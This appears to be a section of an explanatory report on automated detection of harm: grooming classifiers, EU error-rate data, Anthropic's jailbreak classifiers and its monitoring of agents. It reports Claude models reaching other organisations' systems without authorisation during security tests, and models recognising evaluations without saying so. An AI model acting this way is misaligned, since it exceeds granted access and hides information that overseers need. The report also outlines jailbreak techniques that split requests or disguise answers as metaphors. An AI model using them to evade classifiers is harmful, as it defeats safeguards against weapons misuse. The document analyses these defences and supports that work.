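Reviewers who see only a score for a user or a conversation still have to find the messages that matter. *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* (2023), from Thorn, an organisation that develops technology against child sexual abuse, describes a system that also highlights those messages. The system starts with a language model trained on the language of grooming. Further classifiers label each message with categories such as exposure to sexual material or an attempt to meet a child, and the system scores the whole conversation. A platform's staff use the score to decide what to review first.

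Some of these categories describe steps that an offender may be unable to skip. In the experiment by An and colleagues, labeling individual turns also greatly reduced false alarms. Both are reasons to expect Thorn's approach to work better than a single label for a whole chat, but Thorn's announcement gives no error rates. A classifier that labels messages can also rely on a shallow cue, for instance by treating any mention of a meeting as an attempt to arrange one.

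### Error rates under the EU's privacy exemption

European Union law restricts the scanning of private messages. A 2021 regulation temporarily exempted services that voluntarily look for child sexual abuse, and required them to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the figures for 2023 and 2024. Of the five companies that submitted data, only Yubo, a social app, reported an error rate for grooming detection.

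| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the error rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action |
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged files that reviewers did not confirm as abuse material |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Files it acted on and later restored |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account decisions reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | – | – | Too little data |

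These figures aren't comparable. Google's concern matching known images, which is much easier than judging a conversation. Meta's count only errors that users appealed. In 2023 users challenged the removal or other treatment of 254,500 files, and Meta restored 11,600 of them (4.6%), but that rate doesn't measure errors among the millions of files that no one appealed. LinkedIn reported 0%, but it had received no appeals.

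The Commission also reports Yubo's 87% precision as accuracy. It then cites research in which detectors reached 92% accuracy, a different measure that means little when harmful conversations are rare.

A precision of 87% is far higher than the 0.9% in the opening example. If one conversation in 10,000 on Yubo were grooming and the tool caught 90% of them, it could reach that precision only by wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless conversation in 74,000. Grooming may be more common on Yubo than one conversation in 10,000. The tool may also flag only the clearest cases and miss many others. Precision doesn't measure missed cases, and the Commission's report doesn't give any company's recall.

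The report describes text-based tools as detecting patterns "without being able to deduce the substance of the content". The Commission may mean this to reassure people about privacy. If it is literally true, these tools can judge a conversation only by cues that accompany grooming.

Counts of reports don't show whether detection has improved. NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024. The increase could reflect more grooming, better detection or a change in what companies report.

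Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, criticizes the Commission's findings in *Chat control evaluation report*. He objects that the data collection failed, that nobody can link the scanning to convictions, and that the error rates are significant. The Commission's own report largely supports the first two objections. It describes the national data as "incomplete and fragmented" and can't give a reliable number of convictions. The third objection fits Yubo's figures better than Google's.

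The Commission concedes that the data are insufficient to decide whether the exemption is proportionate, though it sees no sign that the exemption is disproportionate. It points to thousands of children whom authorities identified in the period, but Germany's figures of 18,000 to 20,000 children a year may include cases with no connection to the internet.

The exemption lapsed in April 2026. Parliament voted for a narrower version in July, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) records, and member states adopted a temporary regime later that month. The regime runs until April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that it excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

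On end-to-end encrypted apps, the company can't read messages on its servers, so a monitor there has no text to judge and offenders don't need to disguise what they write. Reports to NCMEC about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the wider fall in reports partly to encryption. Detection on users' devices might be an alternative. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a session-level detector without collecting users' raw messages and lost only a little performance, but they tested it on the same sting chats that other researchers have used.

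### Why Anthropic's classifier reads the question with the answer

A chatbot company can read both sides of a conversation and stop a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Its developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. Outsiders spent thousands of hours trying to get past a prototype. The system refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

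*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two weaknesses found in later tests. Some attacks scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking text, and the chatbot put it back together. Others made the chatbot answer in substitute terms or metaphors that were sometimes impossible to interpret without the prompt, so a classifier that receives only the reply may not have enough evidence to detect the harm.

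Anthropic therefore adopted an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then the reply together with the prompt as each new batch of tokens arrives. The developers didn't need to train it specially, because their existing prompt classifier also worked on whole exchanges.

The disguises also give the attacker worse answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks that used such disguises, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

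The table compares a version of the old design with three later systems that all read the question and answer together. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
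| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old design, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, a difference at least this large in the new design's favour would occur about one time in four. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large between them and the old design would occur by chance only about one time in 20. The evidence for reading both halves of an exchange together is therefore fairly good, although the protected chatbots and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

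The final system uses so little compute because a probe on the chatbot's own activations screens every exchange and sends only about 5.5% to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier is therefore useful, but only for the exchanges that the probe passes on.

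Most of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% has causes other than the new design, because the version of the old design in the table refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused every such exchange, four out of five refusals would still be mistakes.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no attack that got all eight answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The two-stage system's bounty programme, which paid outsiders for successful attacks, had also produced no attack of that kind. Experts working outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that produces no such attack is therefore limited evidence about what a determined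 expert could do.

Automation may now matter more than the hours people spend looking for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company compared with its bounties on biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic aimed for the attacker to match or exceed what all the participants found together, and said in October that it had. The company can use such a tool to find weaknesses first, but a well-funded adversary could presumably build one too.

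A classifier can also fail without any clever attack. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month classifier gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Tests of how well a classifier resists rewriting don't reveal a gap like this.

### Monitoring agents at Anthropic

An incomplete search also delayed the discovery of harmful behaviour by Anthropic's agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were offline, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, one of which contained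 a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, far rarer than in the opening example.

A web address is a simple surface feature, and almost all the transcripts that contained one were harmless. It is still a sensible filter here, because an agent can hardly reach an outside system without some kind of address. The search found the four known incidents again, but this is weaker evidence of high recall than finding unknown ones would be, because the researchers knew what those four looked like when they designed the search.

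Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. Monitoring after the fact leaves time for a slower, more careful review, but it can't prevent irreversible damage. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models is low.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version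 led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitors, so it is a well-informed outside judgement of Anthropic's evidence and does not measure how much the monitors miss. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but made no redactions.

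Anthropic is also developing monitors that don't depend on what an agent writes, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Some of its production monitors are now based on tools that translate a model's internal activations into text, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

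One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Denamganaï tested on open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its descriptions of the model's activations revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

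Those checks are necessary because training rewards a description for making the activations easy to reconstruct, not for being true.
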